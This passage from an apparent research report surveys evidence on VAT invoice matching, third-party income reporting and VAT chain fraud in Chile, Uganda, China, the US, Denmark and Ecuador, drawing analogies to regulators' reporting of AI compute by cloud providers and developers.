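The sum recovered is the unpaid tax plus the penalty. Hoseini reported penalties of 20% to 100% of the evaded tax in the UK, while in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia a cheat could have to pay two to ten times the tax. If B saves 10 in tax by inflating its purchase, the UK would recover between 12 and 20. B would gain on average unless the chance of detection was above 83% with the lowest UK penalty, or above 50% with the highest.

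Hoseini's model also helps to compare B with C. It assumes that an auditor who visits a firm is certain to find false figures for trade with other registered firms, because the partner has the matching invoice. Sales to consumers have no matching invoice, so the chance of finding them is only as high as the share of them that the firm hid. If auditors visit one firm in ten at random, then:

- B's false purchase has a 10% chance of detection, so the state would have to recover 100, ten times the tax saved, to deter it.
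- C's hidden 100, a quarter of its sales, has a 2.5% chance. The state would have to recover 800, or 40 times the tax saved.

Suppose the tax office receives every invoice electronically, compares them all and follows up every mismatch. B's chance of getting caught rises to nearly 100%, so even the mildest UK penalty is enough. C's chance is still 2.5%. Most offices fall in between because they can follow up only some mismatches. If an office checks 2% of invoices at random, a firm with one false invoice has a 2% chance of being caught, and a firm with ten has about an 18% chance.

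The invoice affects only one term in the inequality, the chance of detection. The tax B saves by lying and the penalty it risks are the same as they would be if A kept no books. If the tax office never checks, the chance of detection is zero and the invoice makes no difference. Pomeranz calls the word "self-enforcement" misleading because the mechanism works only alongside a credible threat from the tax authority. When she ran her experiments, most Chilean firms kept their invoices in handwritten books that officials saw only during an audit. The office could routinely compare records only for very large firms and the few that filed online, and each year it wrote to the roughly 50,000 taxpayers with the largest discrepancies.

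"Self-enforcing" is also misleading because B wants an invoice that the tax office will accept, but has no reason to care whether A actually pays the 20. Keen and Smith cite the economists Hemming and Kay, who had earlier called self-enforcement "illusory" for this reason. If A issues a valid invoice and then disappears with the tax, B still gets its credit, and missing traders and ghost firms exploit this. B checks only that the invoice exists and shows the right amount, so the tax office has to check everything else, including whether A paid.

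### Honest chains and hidden chains

A, B and C are all registered firms that lie about some of their sales, but a firm can also stay outside the VAT system. De Paula and Scheinkman argue in *Value Added Taxes, Chain Effects and Informality* that the input credit encourages registered firms to trade with other registered firms, and unregistered firms to trade with other unregistered firms.

In the cotton chain, a registered farmer charges 120, including 20 of VAT. Suppose an unregistered farmer offers the same cotton for 110. A registered factory would get the 20 back as a credit, so it compares 110 with 100 and buys from the registered farmer. An unregistered factory can't claim the credit, so it compares 110 with 120 and buys from the unregistered farmer. Any unregistered price between 100 and 120 leads to the same choices.

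In de Paula and Scheinkman's model, unregistered firms pay no tax but have to stay small to avoid being caught. If the authorities become more tolerant of unregistered farmers, the supply of untaxed cotton rises and its price falls. Some cloth factories then find it worthwhile to leave the tax system too. Similarly, tolerance of unregistered factories keeps unregistered farmers in business. Stricter enforcement at either stage pushes firms at the other stage to register.

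They tested this on a 2003 survey of about 48,000 very small Brazilian businesses, of which only 13% had registered for tax. Businesses that sold mainly to firms with more than five employees were about 6 percentage points more likely to have registered than similar businesses that sold mainly to individuals. For those selling mainly to smaller firms, the difference was about 2 points. Businesses were also more likely to register if labour inspectors had been more active in their suppliers' or customers' industries.

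These correlations could arise because well-run businesses both register and attract larger customers. Better evidence comes from products that Brazil taxes at a single stage. A tyre manufacturer, for example, pays all the VAT on a tyre, based on an estimate of its final price, so the distributor, the parts shop and the garage owe no VAT and get no credits. If good management explained the link, it should appear in these industries too. But de Paula and Scheinkman found no sign there that businesses selling to other firms were more likely to register, and those selling to small firms were less likely to. This suggests that the credit is what links the firms.

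The businesses in these industries were nevertheless 7.8 percentage points more likely to have registered than others in the survey. De Paula and Scheinkman think this is probably because Brazil uses the single-stage method in chains that include a large producer, which can't easily hide. Once that producer has paid the tax for everyone, the small firms after it have less to lose by registering.

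## Does checking invoices against each other raise compliance?

Checking invoices against each other does raise compliance, but mostly where firms expect the tax office to act on what it finds. In theory, invoices deter cheating because firms could be caught. Researchers can test this by changing how likely detection seems and watching which figures firms revise. Pomeranz did this in Chile, where firms mostly kept the records themselves. A later trial did the same in Uganda, where the tax office already held both the buyer's and the seller's figures but rarely compared them.

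### A weak response as evidence

Pomeranz's first experiment covered 445,734 small and medium-sized Chilean firms. The tax authority sent letters to about 102,000 of them, most in December 2008 and the rest five months later. It told these firms that it had picked them at random for analysis and might summon them for an audit if it found irregularities. About 306,600 firms received no letter.

Over the next four months, the letters raised median VAT by 7.6%. That was only 1,326 pesos a month, or less than $3, because the typical firm was tiny. Fear of an audit seems to explain the increase, because other letters did not have the same effect. The authority also sent about 18,500 firms a letter about new features on its website, which had no measurable effect. A letter praising Chileans' honesty in paying tax, sent to about as many firms, had little effect.

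Chilean tax forms list sales to consumers separately from sales to other firms, so Pomeranz could see which figure moved. She looked at the 133,156 firms that made both kinds of sale and counted how many declared more than in the same month a year earlier. The letter raised that share by 1.33 percentage points for sales to consumers. For sales to other firms the increase was 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Purchases, which also leave an invoice in someone else's books, barely moved either. (These numbers understate how many firms responded, since they count only the firms that the letter pushed past last year's figure.)

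The letter had almost no effect on the sales that invoices covered, which is evidence that invoices work. Suppose a firm hides 10% of its sales to consumers and 10% of its sales to other firms. An auditor can find the hidden business sales in the customers' books but has little hope of finding the hidden consumer sales. If an audit suddenly looks more likely, the firm should correct its business sales first. Chilean firms instead mainly corrected their sales to consumers. Pomeranz concludes that they had few hidden business sales left to correct, because the invoices had already deterred them.

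She had to infer this because audits rarely reveal how much a firm has sold without receipts. She also had to assume that the two kinds of sale don't differ in some other way that matters. Firms might have thought the letter was about shop sales, for example, though almost 100 business owners and staff who saw it beforehand didn't seem to read it that way. Collusion could also produce a weak response, and it is harder to dismiss. If a firm and its customer have both left a sale off their books, an auditor would struggle to find it, and the firm might not want to restore it without the customer's agreement.

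The experiment helps explain why small firms have a worse reputation for evasion than large ones. Small firms responded more strongly to the letter, but they also sell more to consumers. Once Pomeranz accounted for sales to consumers, up to two-thirds of the difference in response disappeared, although she warns against relying on the exact share.

### Audits that reach the supplier

The second experiment tested for the mechanism in firms where it appeared to have failed. Pomeranz and the tax authority chose 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms that officials suspected of evasion. On average, these firms declared sales worth about two-thirds of their purchases. In December 2008 the authority told a random half of them to expect an audit between June and August. It later began summoning all 5,600.

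At each audit, officials recorded the firm's suppliers and customers from the three months before the announcement. Pomeranz checked whether those trading partners paid more VAT afterward. An announcement raised the share of suppliers paying more than they had a year earlier by 4.28 percentage points. The share of customers paying more changed by −0.26 points, effectively zero. The same happened in the cotton chain when the factory expected an audit and insisted on proper invoices. If suppliers had paid more simply because the news spread as gossip, customers would presumably have paid more too.

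The authority audited only 27% of the 5,600 firms, because notices went out late and then a very large earthquake struck. That left 2,829 trading partners to study. Firms with and without an announcement were equally likely to reach the audit stage and were similar beforehand, except that the group with an announcement included more farms. The missing audits therefore probably didn't bias the comparison, but they made it less precise. The 95% interval is about 1.3 to 7.3 points for suppliers and about −3.5 to 3.0 for customers, so a modest increase among customers remains possible.

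These firms were subject to the same VAT law as everyone else and used the same stamped, numbered invoices, yet many seem to have evaded tax until an audit looked certain. Pomeranz thinks they had correctly judged that nobody was likely to check.

### Two reports that nobody compares

Uganda gives a better idea of what double reporting achieves by itself. Since 2012, every VAT-registered firm there has had to file electronic returns that list each sale to and purchase from other registered firms. The Uganda Revenue Authority therefore receives two reports of the same transaction, much as a compute regulator might from a cloud provider and a developer.

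Almunia, Hjort and colleagues, in *Strategic or Confused Firms?*, compared these reports for 2013 to 2016. They added up each pair of firms' transactions by month, ignored small rounding differences and didn't count a sale as a mismatch just because one firm filed it late. The two firms' figures still differed in 79% of cases. The seller reported less than the buyer in 47% of all cases, which can save one of them tax. The buyer reported less in the other 32%, which usually means one of them pays more tax. In 84% of the mismatches, one firm reported the trade and the other reported none at all.

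A single mismatch doesn't show which firm is wrong, but mismatches with many partners can. If a seller's figures fall short of nearly all its customers' figures, the seller is probably the one misreporting. Almunia and colleagues used this idea to estimate how each firm tended to report, and found that about 75% of firms misreported in ways that lowered their tax, while about 25% regularly misreported in ways that raised it.

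The costly errors could be deliberate, for example to make a firm look less suspicious, but many are probably mistakes. Importers declare the same goods both to customs and in their VAT returns, so no second company is involved. The two figures differed in 48% of cases, and in 34% the firm claimed less in its VAT return than it had declared at customs, giving up part of its deduction.

The theory assumes that firms know what they bought and report whatever suits them best. A quarter of Ugandan firms did not consistently do either. If the tax office had investigated every mismatch, it would have spent much of its time on clerical errors. A compute regulator would deal with far fewer and more sophisticated companies, but they would be converting between chips, hours and FLOP, which creates new ways to make honest mistakes.

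Mismatched reports cost the government a net total of about $384 million over the period, or 4% of all the tax it collected, even after counting the roughly $138 million it gained from firms that overpaid.

### Pointing out the mismatch

In 2018, the Revenue Authority looked at individual transactions only during audits. That year, it worked with researchers to find out what would happen if firms learned that it could compare transactions. *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance* (Almunia, Henning and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

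The researchers started with 11,036 pairs of firms in which the seller had reported less than the buyer and the gaps added up to more than about $300 over ten months. Many firms appeared in several pairs, which was a problem for a randomised trial because a firm that received a letter about one customer might change what it reported about another. So the researchers picked a pair at random, removed every other suspicious pair involving either firm, and repeated this until there were no pairs left to pick. The final sample was 1,235 pairs with no firms in common.

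They then randomly chose whether the authority would write to the seller, the buyer, both or neither. Each letter listed up to three months in which the two firms' figures disagreed. The authority asked for corrected returns, said it had a new way to detect such gaps, and mentioned fines and prosecution.

The firms that received letters, or whose partners did, corrected 23.8% of the listed discrepancies. In the control group the figure was 1.6%.

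| Letter sent to | Discrepancies corrected | Corrected by the seller | Corrected by the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Buyer only | 13.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% |
| Seller only | 26.0% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| Both firms | 31.6% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

Sellers made most of the corrections, which suggests that they had caused most of the discrepancies. When only the buyer got a letter, sellers who had heard nothing from the authority still corrected 9.2% of the discrepancies, more than six times the control rate. Because the pairs were separate, Almunia and colleagues conclude that the buyers must have told them. Of the buyers in this group that contacted the authority, 79% blamed the other firm. This is close to what supporters of VAT mean by firms checking each other, but the buyers acted only after the tax office sent them a letter.

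The letters also affected transactions they hadn't listed. Pairs with further discrepancies corrected 11.3% of them, compared with 1.1% in the control group. Sellers corrected 3.2% of their discrepancies with other customers, compared with 0.4% in the control group. This effect on sellers' other discrepancies came almost entirely from pairs in which both firms had received a letter, perhaps because a firm took the new system more seriously once it heard that its partner had received one too.

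Matching can easily raise false alarms. After the trial, the researchers discovered that an error in extracting the records had counted some purchases twice. Without the duplicates, 28% of the pairs they had selected no longer had a large enough discrepancy to qualify. Both firms in such a pair could have reported correctly, because the error came from the software used to compare the reports. The researchers left these pairs out of the analysis, and the error probably didn't distort the results, since it had affected all the groups about equally.

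### Matching figures, little extra tax

The corrections brought in surprisingly little money because Ugandan sellers fixed the mismatch without declaring much more in total. They report only a single monthly total for sales to consumers and unregistered firms, which the authority can't check against anyone else's records.

Suppose a wholesaler sells 60 to a registered shop and 60 to consumers. It declares only 80, all of it as sales to consumers. The shop reports a purchase of 60, which doesn't match the wholesaler's return. When the tax authority sends a letter about the mismatch, the wholesaler amends its return to show 60 sold to the shop and 20 sold to consumers. The figures for the shop now match, but the wholesaler still pays tax on only 80.

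For the months listed in the letters, sellers in the trial added an average of $512 a month to their reported sales to other registered firms but cut their reported sales to consumers by $309, which cancelled about 60% of the increase. The VAT they owed rose by only $13 a month. Over the whole trial, the extra VAT came to $35,555. The letters were a good investment mainly because they cost only $5,716.

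The authority can prove evasion from the invoices alone only if a seller's customers report buying more than the seller's total declared sales. The shop's 60 is well below the wholesaler's 80, so the wholesaler can claim that it put the sale in the wrong box. Sellers who contacted the authority gave this explanation most often. A cloud provider could use the same excuse if it had to report its largest customers by name but could report everyone else's hours, or its own internal use, as one total.

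The improvement in reporting lasted for at least ten months. Before the letters, sellers in the control group had reported less than their buyers in 79% of the months when the pair traded. The letters reduced this by 15 percentage points. The pairs didn't report trading less often or in smaller amounts, so Almunia and colleagues found no sign that firms had started hiding sales together. But sellers' reporting of trade with other partners showed no lasting improvement, and the researchers couldn't detect an increase in the total VAT that sellers owed. Their best estimate was a rise of $628 a month, with too much uncertainty to rule out zero.

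The effect of Chile's audit letters also faded. Median VAT rose by about 12% at first but was back at the control group's level after about 15 months. The Chilean authority had not increased its audits to back up the letters, and Pomeranz warns that a tax office that kept sending letters without doing so could lose credibility. A letter can make firms expect a follow-up, but they will probably stop expecting one if none comes.

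### Matching every invoice

China went much further than sending letters. When it introduced VAT nationwide in 1994, firms took paper invoices to the local tax office, and officials who wanted to verify a purchase had to find the seller's copy by hand. Firms could change a handwritten figure or make up an invoice with little risk of being caught. In a 50-city pilot, typists entered invoices into a central database, but they made errors, and firms could still claim false purchases from sellers outside those cities. The government dropped the pilot by the end of 1996.

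The second attempt, in 2001, covered the whole country. Firms had to print invoices by computer, first for the largest transactions and by January 2003 for all of them. Each invoice carried an encrypted code, which the system sent to a national database along with the value of the sale. An official could look up the code to see whether the purchase had taken place, because the code on a buyer's made-up invoice wouldn't be in the database.

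Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Adoption and Taxation*, estimated how much the reform raised from large manufacturers. They compared industries because the reform applied everywhere at once, which left no untouched region as a control group. Chinese firms could deduct materials from their VAT but not wages or rent, so industries that spent a lot on wages had fewer genuine deductions and more to gain from false ones. If the reform stopped false deductions, those industries should have changed the most.

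For a firm with the average share of non-deductible costs, the estimates imply that deductions fell by about 37%. Declared sales didn't rise and, if anything, fell slightly. The additional VAT amounted to about 13.7% of the growth in these firms' average payments from 1998 to 2007. The reform therefore seems to have raised VAT by cutting false purchase claims, with no sign that it exposed hidden sales.

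The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. *Computerizing VAT Invoices in China* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the research, credited the reform with 27.1% of VAT revenue over the following five years. The 2024 version puts the gain at 11.7% of China's VAT revenue in 2000. The two measures aren't quite comparable, but they suggest gains of rather different sizes. *The Dynamic Effects of Computerizing VAT Invoices in China* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that the gains shrank over time, at least partly because firms produced less. Some firms may have depended on evasion to keep their costs down.

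Both China and Uganda collected invoice data centrally, so the database alone can't explain why China did better. Chinese officials used the data to check deductions, and a firm with a false invoice had good reason to expect the invoice to fail. Ugandan firms had little reason to think anyone was checking. The Chinese government also received its copy of the invoice at the time of the sale, before either firm had filed a return. This is a stronger check than comparing two reports that the firms write later, when they have had time to coordinate false accounts.

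Evidence from India supports the same conclusion. In *Enforcement in Value Added Tax*, Mittal and Mahajan (2017) used five years of VAT returns from all of Delhi to study a policy that gave the tax authority better information about which firms traded with each other. A conference abstract of the work, *VAT in Emerging Economies* (2017), describes the effect as large and statistically significant. But Delhi had few resources for audits and most of its firms paid no VAT, which limited what better information could achieve. India now cross-checks reports under its national goods and services tax. According to ICPP's *Economics of GST Evasion in the Indian Context*, a supplier's reported sales should match the credits its customers claim, and a mismatch is a possible sign of evasion.

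### What matching leaves uncollected

The VAT gap is the difference between the VAT a country could collect under its own rules and the VAT it does collect. The International Monetary Fund put Uganda's gap at around 60% of potential VAT in 2014, as Almunia and colleagues note.

A rough calculation shows how much of that gap matching could close. Mismatched reports cost Uganda 4% of its total tax revenue. VAT supplies about 30% of tax revenue, so the loss equals about 13% of the VAT collected. If 60% of potential VAT is missing, the missing amount is one and a half times the amount collected. On these figures, mismatches account for only about a tenth of the gap:

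0.13 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.09

The estimates come from different sources and slightly different years, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Still, it suggests that Uganda would fall far short of full collection even if every pair of reports agreed at their true values. The rest of the gap presumably includes hidden sales to consumers, firms that never register, and sales that both parties leave out. Even in Chile, where the tax authority is considered effective, official estimates of VAT evasion since 1990 have ranged from 12% to 27%.

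Some governments have also tried to record the final sale. Some make shops use electronic billing machines, which record each sale at the till. Fan and colleagues cite estimates that these machines raised VAT payments by 8% on average in Rwanda and by about 22% in Ethiopia. The Brazilian state of São Paulo instead pays consumers to ask for receipts. Naritomi studied that scheme in *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (2019). Almunia and colleagues list that paper among several studies from middle-income countries in which a better ability to cross-check records tended to reduce evasion.

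## What does third-party reporting achieve in income tax?

People declare almost all the income that their employers and banks report to the tax office, but far less of the income that nobody else reports. These reports raise much less tax when they cover only one of the figures that determine a tax bill, because a taxpayer can correct that figure and falsify another.

A third-party report differs from a VAT invoice mainly in the reporter's incentives. When the cloth factory reports a purchase of cotton, it is claiming a deduction, so it benefits from a high figure. A bank that reports a customer's interest usually gains nothing from a false figure. It reports because the law requires it to, and the tax office compares its figure with the customer's return. A cloud provider required to report on a developer would be in much the same position as the bank, except that the developer might be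 one of its largest customers.

Employers often also withhold income tax, deducting it from wages and sending it to the state before the employee files a return. An employee who then understates their salary has to claim a refund to benefit, while a self-employed plumber who understates their income pays less tax in the first place. *The Federal Tax Gap* (McDermott, 2023) notes that whoever files the report typically also sends the taxpayer a copy, which helps prevent honest mistakes.

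### Misreporting by type of income

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audits a random sample of individual returns to estimate how much income people misreport. Its *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022) groups income by how much of it third parties report.

| Third-party reporting | Main types of income | Share misreported | Tax lost per year |
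|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial, with withholding | Wages, salaries and tips | 1% | $7 billion |
| Substantial, without withholding | Pensions, interest, dividends, social security and unemployment benefits | 6% | $15 billion |
| Some | Capital gains, income from partnerships and some small corporations | 15% | $43 billion |
| Little or none | Profits of one-owner businesses and farms, rents and royalties | 55% | $126 billion |

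The shares are net, so people who declare too much partly offset those who declare too little. The pattern was similar for 2008 to 2010, when the shares were 1%, 7%, 19% and 63%.

The IRS does not seem to have published newer rates. Its *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) put the tax that people and companies failed to pay on time at $696 billion, including $179 billion on income with little or no reporting. But the projections assume that people still misreport each type of income at the 2014–2016 rates, so they can't show whether behaviour has changed. The agency was due to release figures for 2023 in autumn 2025. They still had not appeared in September 2026, according to Bell (2026), *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*. That month, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed in *Tax Fraud* (2026) that 2022 was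 the latest year with an estimate of total tax owed.

For compute, the 6% is a better benchmark than the 1%, because a regulator could get reports from cloud providers but would have no tax to withhold.

### How much of the difference comes from reporting

Third-party reports probably wouldn't cut misreporting of business profits from 55% to 6%, because the income that governments already require reports on would be fairly hard to hide anyway. It tends to come from large organisations that each make many regular payments. A salary passes through a company's payroll and usually a bank account, whereas a plumber may take cash from dozens of households that keep no books. People who want to hide income may also choose work that makes it easy.

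Profits are also harder to verify than wages because they depend on both revenue and costs, and the owner can misstate either. Even if every household reported what it paid the plumber, the tax office would still have to rely on the plumber's own figures for the cost of tools and fuel.

Some of the detailed rates also don't fit the pattern that more reporting means less misreporting. People misreport 12% of unemployment benefits and 13% of taxable social security benefits, although the government itself pays and reports them. The rate for partnership income, which has less reporting, is about the same (12%). For social security, part of the explanation may be that the taxable share of the benefit depends on the recipient's other income, so somebody who hides rent may also understate the taxable benefit.

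The 55% also depends heavily on a statistical adjustment, because auditors miss a lot of income when they have no third-party documents. The IRS discovered this in 1976, when it had auditors examine returns without those documents and then checked the results against the documents. For every dollar of undeclared income the auditors had found, the documents showed another $2.28 they had missed. The agency now estimates the missed income by comparing auditors with each other and raising their findings to what a hypothetical best auditor would have found.

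According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), this adjustment increases the estimated tax lost on the profits of sole proprietors, who own unincorporated businesses alone, from $34 billion to $80 billion. IRS officials told GAO that they didn't know whether the method overestimates or underestimates the loss. With the adjustment, sole proprietors misreport an estimated 57% of their income. Without it, the estimate would be roughly 36%, assuming that hidden income shrinks in proportion to the lost tax. That is still far above the rate for wages, so the adjustment may exaggerate the contrast but doesn't create it. Before the adjustment, auditors found that about 65% of people with this kind of income had declared too little, by an average of $13,500.

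There is a similar contrast in Denmark, where reporting is much more complete. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

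The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* put evasion at 0.3% of income that third parties reported and 37% of income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so these rates imply that Danes evaded tax on only about 2% of their income overall:

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37% ≈ 2.1%

Almost nine-tenths of that evasion came from the 5% of income without third-party reports. The true share could be higher, because the auditors probably missed some income that left no records.

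The audits and letters help explain these rates. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) found that audited people declared substantially more self-reported income the following year. Letters also had an effect, which was larger when they announced a higher chance of an audit. The response to letters suggests that honesty alone does not explain Danish compliance. Chilean firms responded to audit letters similarly, mainly correcting the sales that no invoice covered. NBER's summary of the research, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, attributes Denmark's low evasion more to the difficulty of cheating than to moral reluctance.

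But the experiment randomised audits and letters, not third-party reports. A more direct test would examine what happens when a tax office starts using reports on income it could not easily check before.

The US created one such case when it required companies that process card payments to report each business's card receipts to the IRS. Slemrod, Collins and colleagues (2017) studied the effect in *Does Credit-Card Information Reporting Improve Small-Business Tax Compliance?* Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) write in *Dodging the Taxman* that these findings fit a pattern in which businesses shift their misreporting to figures the tax office can't check. For example, a café whose card receipts are reported can still understate its cash takings or overstate its costs.

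### Ecuador's notices

Carrillo and colleagues studied Ecuador, where the tax authority already held third-party reports but had hardly used them. Companies there list their purchases from each supplier in their VAT returns, so the authority can estimate a company's sales by adding up what its customers listed. It also receives data from customs, banks and card companies. The resulting figure is usually a minimum because it omits cash sales to consumers.

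The authority had collected these lists electronically since 2007 but did not compare them with tax returns on a large scale until 2011. Among about 88,500 active companies, 24% of returns declared less revenue than third parties had reported.

In 2011 and 2012 the authority emailed almost 8,000 notices to about 6,500 companies. In each notice, the authority told the company that it had declared less revenue on its 2008, 2009 or 2010 corporate income tax return than the authority's records indicated, and asked for an amended return. The notices for 2009 and 2010 gave the authority's revenue figure, but those for 2008 didn't.

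Companies filed amended returns after only 19% of the notices for 2008, 11% of those for 2009 and 16% of those for 2010. Some notices never arrived, and about 7% of the emails in the later rounds bounced. The authority also had little power to make companies respond. Under Ecuadorian law, it could prosecute a company for failing to amend its return only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which it couldn't afford to do on that scale. Companies with large discrepancies were about as likely to respond as those with small ones.

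Companies that did raise their declared revenue followed the authority's figure closely when they knew it. When the notice gave a figure, they added an average of 93 cents for each dollar of discrepancy, and more than a third of all the companies that amended matched the figure exactly. When the notice gave no figure, they added only 36 cents per dollar. Knowing the authority's figure shouldn't have mattered if they were simply correcting their books.

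The companies then offset almost all of the increase by declaring 96 cents of extra costs for every dollar of revenue they added. Suppose a company had declared revenue of $100,000 and costs of $90,000, and the tax authority's notice put its revenue at $200,000. If it responded like the average company, it would add $93,000 of revenue and about $89,000 of costs. The authority would have found $100,000 of undeclared revenue, but taxable profit would rise by less than $4,000.

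Carrillo and colleagues estimate that the notices raised about $2 million in tax altogether. In the 2009 and 2010 rounds alone, the tax authority could have raised $193 million if every company had accepted the authority's figure and left its own costs unchanged. Even if only the companies that filed amendments had done so, the authority would have raised about $23 million.

The extra costs could in principle have been real. A company that had forgotten to declare a branch, for instance, would have left out both the branch's revenue and its costs. But several facts make honest mistakes an unlikely explanation for most of the changes:

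- 28% of the notified returns had originally declared no revenue at all, and more than half of the discrepancies were above $50,000.
- The profit margin on the newly declared business bore no relation to the margin that the same company had declared before.
- Companies most often added the costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which are harder to verify than production costs.

Carrillo and colleagues had no randomly chosen control group, so they compared each company's return before and after its notice. This comparison is fairly reliable because the tax years were already over, so only the reporting could have changed, and because fewer than 1% of companies without a notice amended their returns.

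### Moving the lie to another line

The authority could check revenue much better than costs. If a company's suppliers report selling it $60,000 of goods, its costs are probably at least $60,000. But it may also have bought from suppliers who reported nothing, so the authority can't reject a claim of $150,000 without an audit. Ghost firms can even supply invoices for the difference. Third-party reports are therefore good evidence that someone has declared too little, but much weaker evidence that someone has declared too much, unless the reports cover every possible source.

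Ugandan wholesalers did something similar when they raised their reported sales to other firms and cut their reported sales to consumers. Carrillo and colleagues also cite research on Philippine customs, where importers switched to another way of avoiding duty after a crackdown on the first. In general, when tax authorities check one line of a return, taxpayers misreport a line that nobody checks, as long as it can offset the first. A wage earner with no business has fewer such lines, which is another reason US wages look so different from profits.

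Tax offices can respond by checking reported costs too, or by reducing their effect on the tax owed. Carrillo and colleagues suggest allowing companies to deduct only costs that are easy to verify. Some governments may do better to tax turnover instead of profits, which leaves costs out of the calculation but distorts business decisions more.

Developers could make similar offsetting adjustments when they report compute. If a regulator questioned the developer that reported using 5 million chip-hours when its cloud provider reported 7.2 million, the developer could accept the provider's total and assign the extra 2.2 million hours to inference. The totals would then match, but the figure for its training run, which determines whether the EU's notification threshold applies, would not change. To prevent this, the provider's report would have to show how the developer used the hours.

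Carrillo and colleagues also found signs that real companies hide purchases, as the tailor did in the cotton chain. In 26% of returns, companies declared lower costs than their suppliers had reported. They probably did so for a similar reason to the tailor's, since Ecuador's tax authority chose whom to audit partly by profit margin.

### Why large employers rarely lie for their staff

All of this assumes that the third party reports truthfully. But an employer could agree with an employee to report a $40,000 salary as $30,000 and share the tax they save. The two reports would match. (The employer would have a smaller wage bill to deduct from its own taxable profit, but it might save on payroll tax.) Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016) offer an explanation of why large firms rarely do this in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*

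Third-party reporting would achieve nothing if an employer and its staff could agree to underreport wages and keep the agreement secret, because they would act as a single taxpayer. But a large modern firm needs accurate records to run a complicated business, and many employees see them. Any one of those employees can take the records to the tax office, perhaps out of conscience or after a quarrel with a manager.

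Suppose that N employees know about the false reports and that each has an independent chance ε of informing. The chance that at least one of them informs is:

1 − (1 − ε)^N

Even a small ε soon adds up. If each employee has a 1% chance of informing, the results are:

| Employees who know | Chance that at least one informs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

By the same calculation as for VAT, a penalty of 20% of the evaded tax deters the firm only if the chance of detection is above 83%. With ε at 1%, the firm needs about 180 employees for the chance to be that high. If the penalty equals the evaded tax, about 70 are enough. The tax office in this example does no audits of its own and only has to act when somebody informs. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez conclude that enforcement can succeed in large firms even with low penalties and few audits. They also use the model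 to explain why governments collect a larger share of national income as economies develop and firms grow.

A reward for informers makes collusion harder still, especially in large firms. Suppose each employee saves $1,000 in tax and the state pays an informer 10% of all the evaded tax it recovers. An informer would lose the $1,000 saving but receive $500 in a firm of five, or $10,000 in a firm of 100. The firm could offer its employees more to keep quiet, but it would have to pay all of them, since any one could claim the reward.

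The weakest assumption is probably that employees decide independently. They may all be loyal to the same founder or afraid of losing their jobs, in which case the hundredth employee adds much less risk of exposure than the first. N also includes only the people who know about the lie, so a firm with 10,000 employees can safely hide a payment that only two directors know about. Large firms may also comply better for other reasons, such as selling less to consumers, as in Chile.

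Cloud providers and AI developers have thousands of employees, so the model gives some reason to expect them to report honestly, and more reason if the law rewarded informers. But some lies would involve fewer employees than others. To hide 2.2 million chip-hours, a provider would have to contradict billing records that its engineers, accountants and sales staff all use. To pass off part of a training run as inference, a developer might need the help of only a few people who knew what the jobs were for.

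## How are VAT chains cheated, and what has worked against it?

In some of the costliest VAT frauds, the two invoices match, so comparing them does not expose the fraud. The best-measured successes against such frauds came from taking away VAT credits from buyers whose suppliers turned out to be fake.

*Overclaimed Refunds, Undeclared Sales, and Invoice Mills* (Waseem 2020), a study of Pakistan, treats unilateral misreporting as a crude form of evasion that matching can detect, while collusion persists despite matching. The table sorts the main frauds by whether they are unilateral or collusive.

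| Fraud | Seller reports | Buyer reports | Does matching catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer invents or inflates an invoice | Nothing, or the true amount | A false purchase | Yes |
| Ghost firm sells a false invoice and files no return | Nothing | A false purchase | Yes, but the ghost may have gone |
| Ghost firm sells a false invoice and reports the sale | A false sale | The same false sale | No |
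| Missing trader charges VAT and disappears | The real sale, or nothing | The real purchase | Not if the trader files first |
| Seller names the wrong buyer | A sale to the wrong firm | A purchase by the wrong firm | No |
| Both firms split a sale to stay below a threshold | Several small sales | Several small purchases | No |
| Both firms leave out a sale | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Shop hides a sale to a consumer | Nothing | Files no report | No |

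### The missing trader

Missing-trader fraud in the EU exploits the way VAT works between member states. A business that sells goods to a business in another member state charges no VAT. The buyer enters the tax on its own return twice, once as tax owed and once as a deduction, so it pays no VAT on the purchase. *Targeting VAT fraud* (Baert, 2026) describes this as a break in the chain of payments.

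Suppose an importer buys phones from a foreign wholesaler for 1,000,000, free of VAT. It sells them to a dealer in its own country for 1,000,000 plus 200,000 of VAT, collects 1,200,000 and disappears without paying the VAT to the state. The dealer holds a valid invoice and deducts 200,000 from its own tax bill. The state loses 200,000 even if the importer filed a return before it disappeared, in which case both firms truthfully reported the same sale and the same tax.

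In the cotton chain, a tailor who never registered cost the state only the tax on the tailor's own stage, because the farmer and the factory had already paid the rest. The importer adds no value, yet it keeps the tax on the full price because nobody before it paid any.

The importer can sell the phones at a loss and still profit from the fraud. If it buys them for 1,000,000 and sells them for 950,000 plus 190,000 of VAT, it receives 1,140,000 and keeps 140,000. The dealer gets the phones 5% below the market price. It may know why they are cheap, or it may think it has found a good supplier, and its invoice looks the same in either case. Fraudsters also pass the goods through extra "buffer" companies to hide the trail. According to Baert, some of these are honest businesses that don't know they are part of a fraud, which makes prosecution harder.

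In carousel fraud, the dealer sells the phones back to the foreign wholesaler. The dealer charges no VAT on an export, so it has no tax bill to set its 200,000 credit against and asks the state for the credit in cash. The wholesaler sells the same phones to a new importer, and the cycle repeats. After ten rounds, the state has paid out 2 million in refunds of tax it never received.

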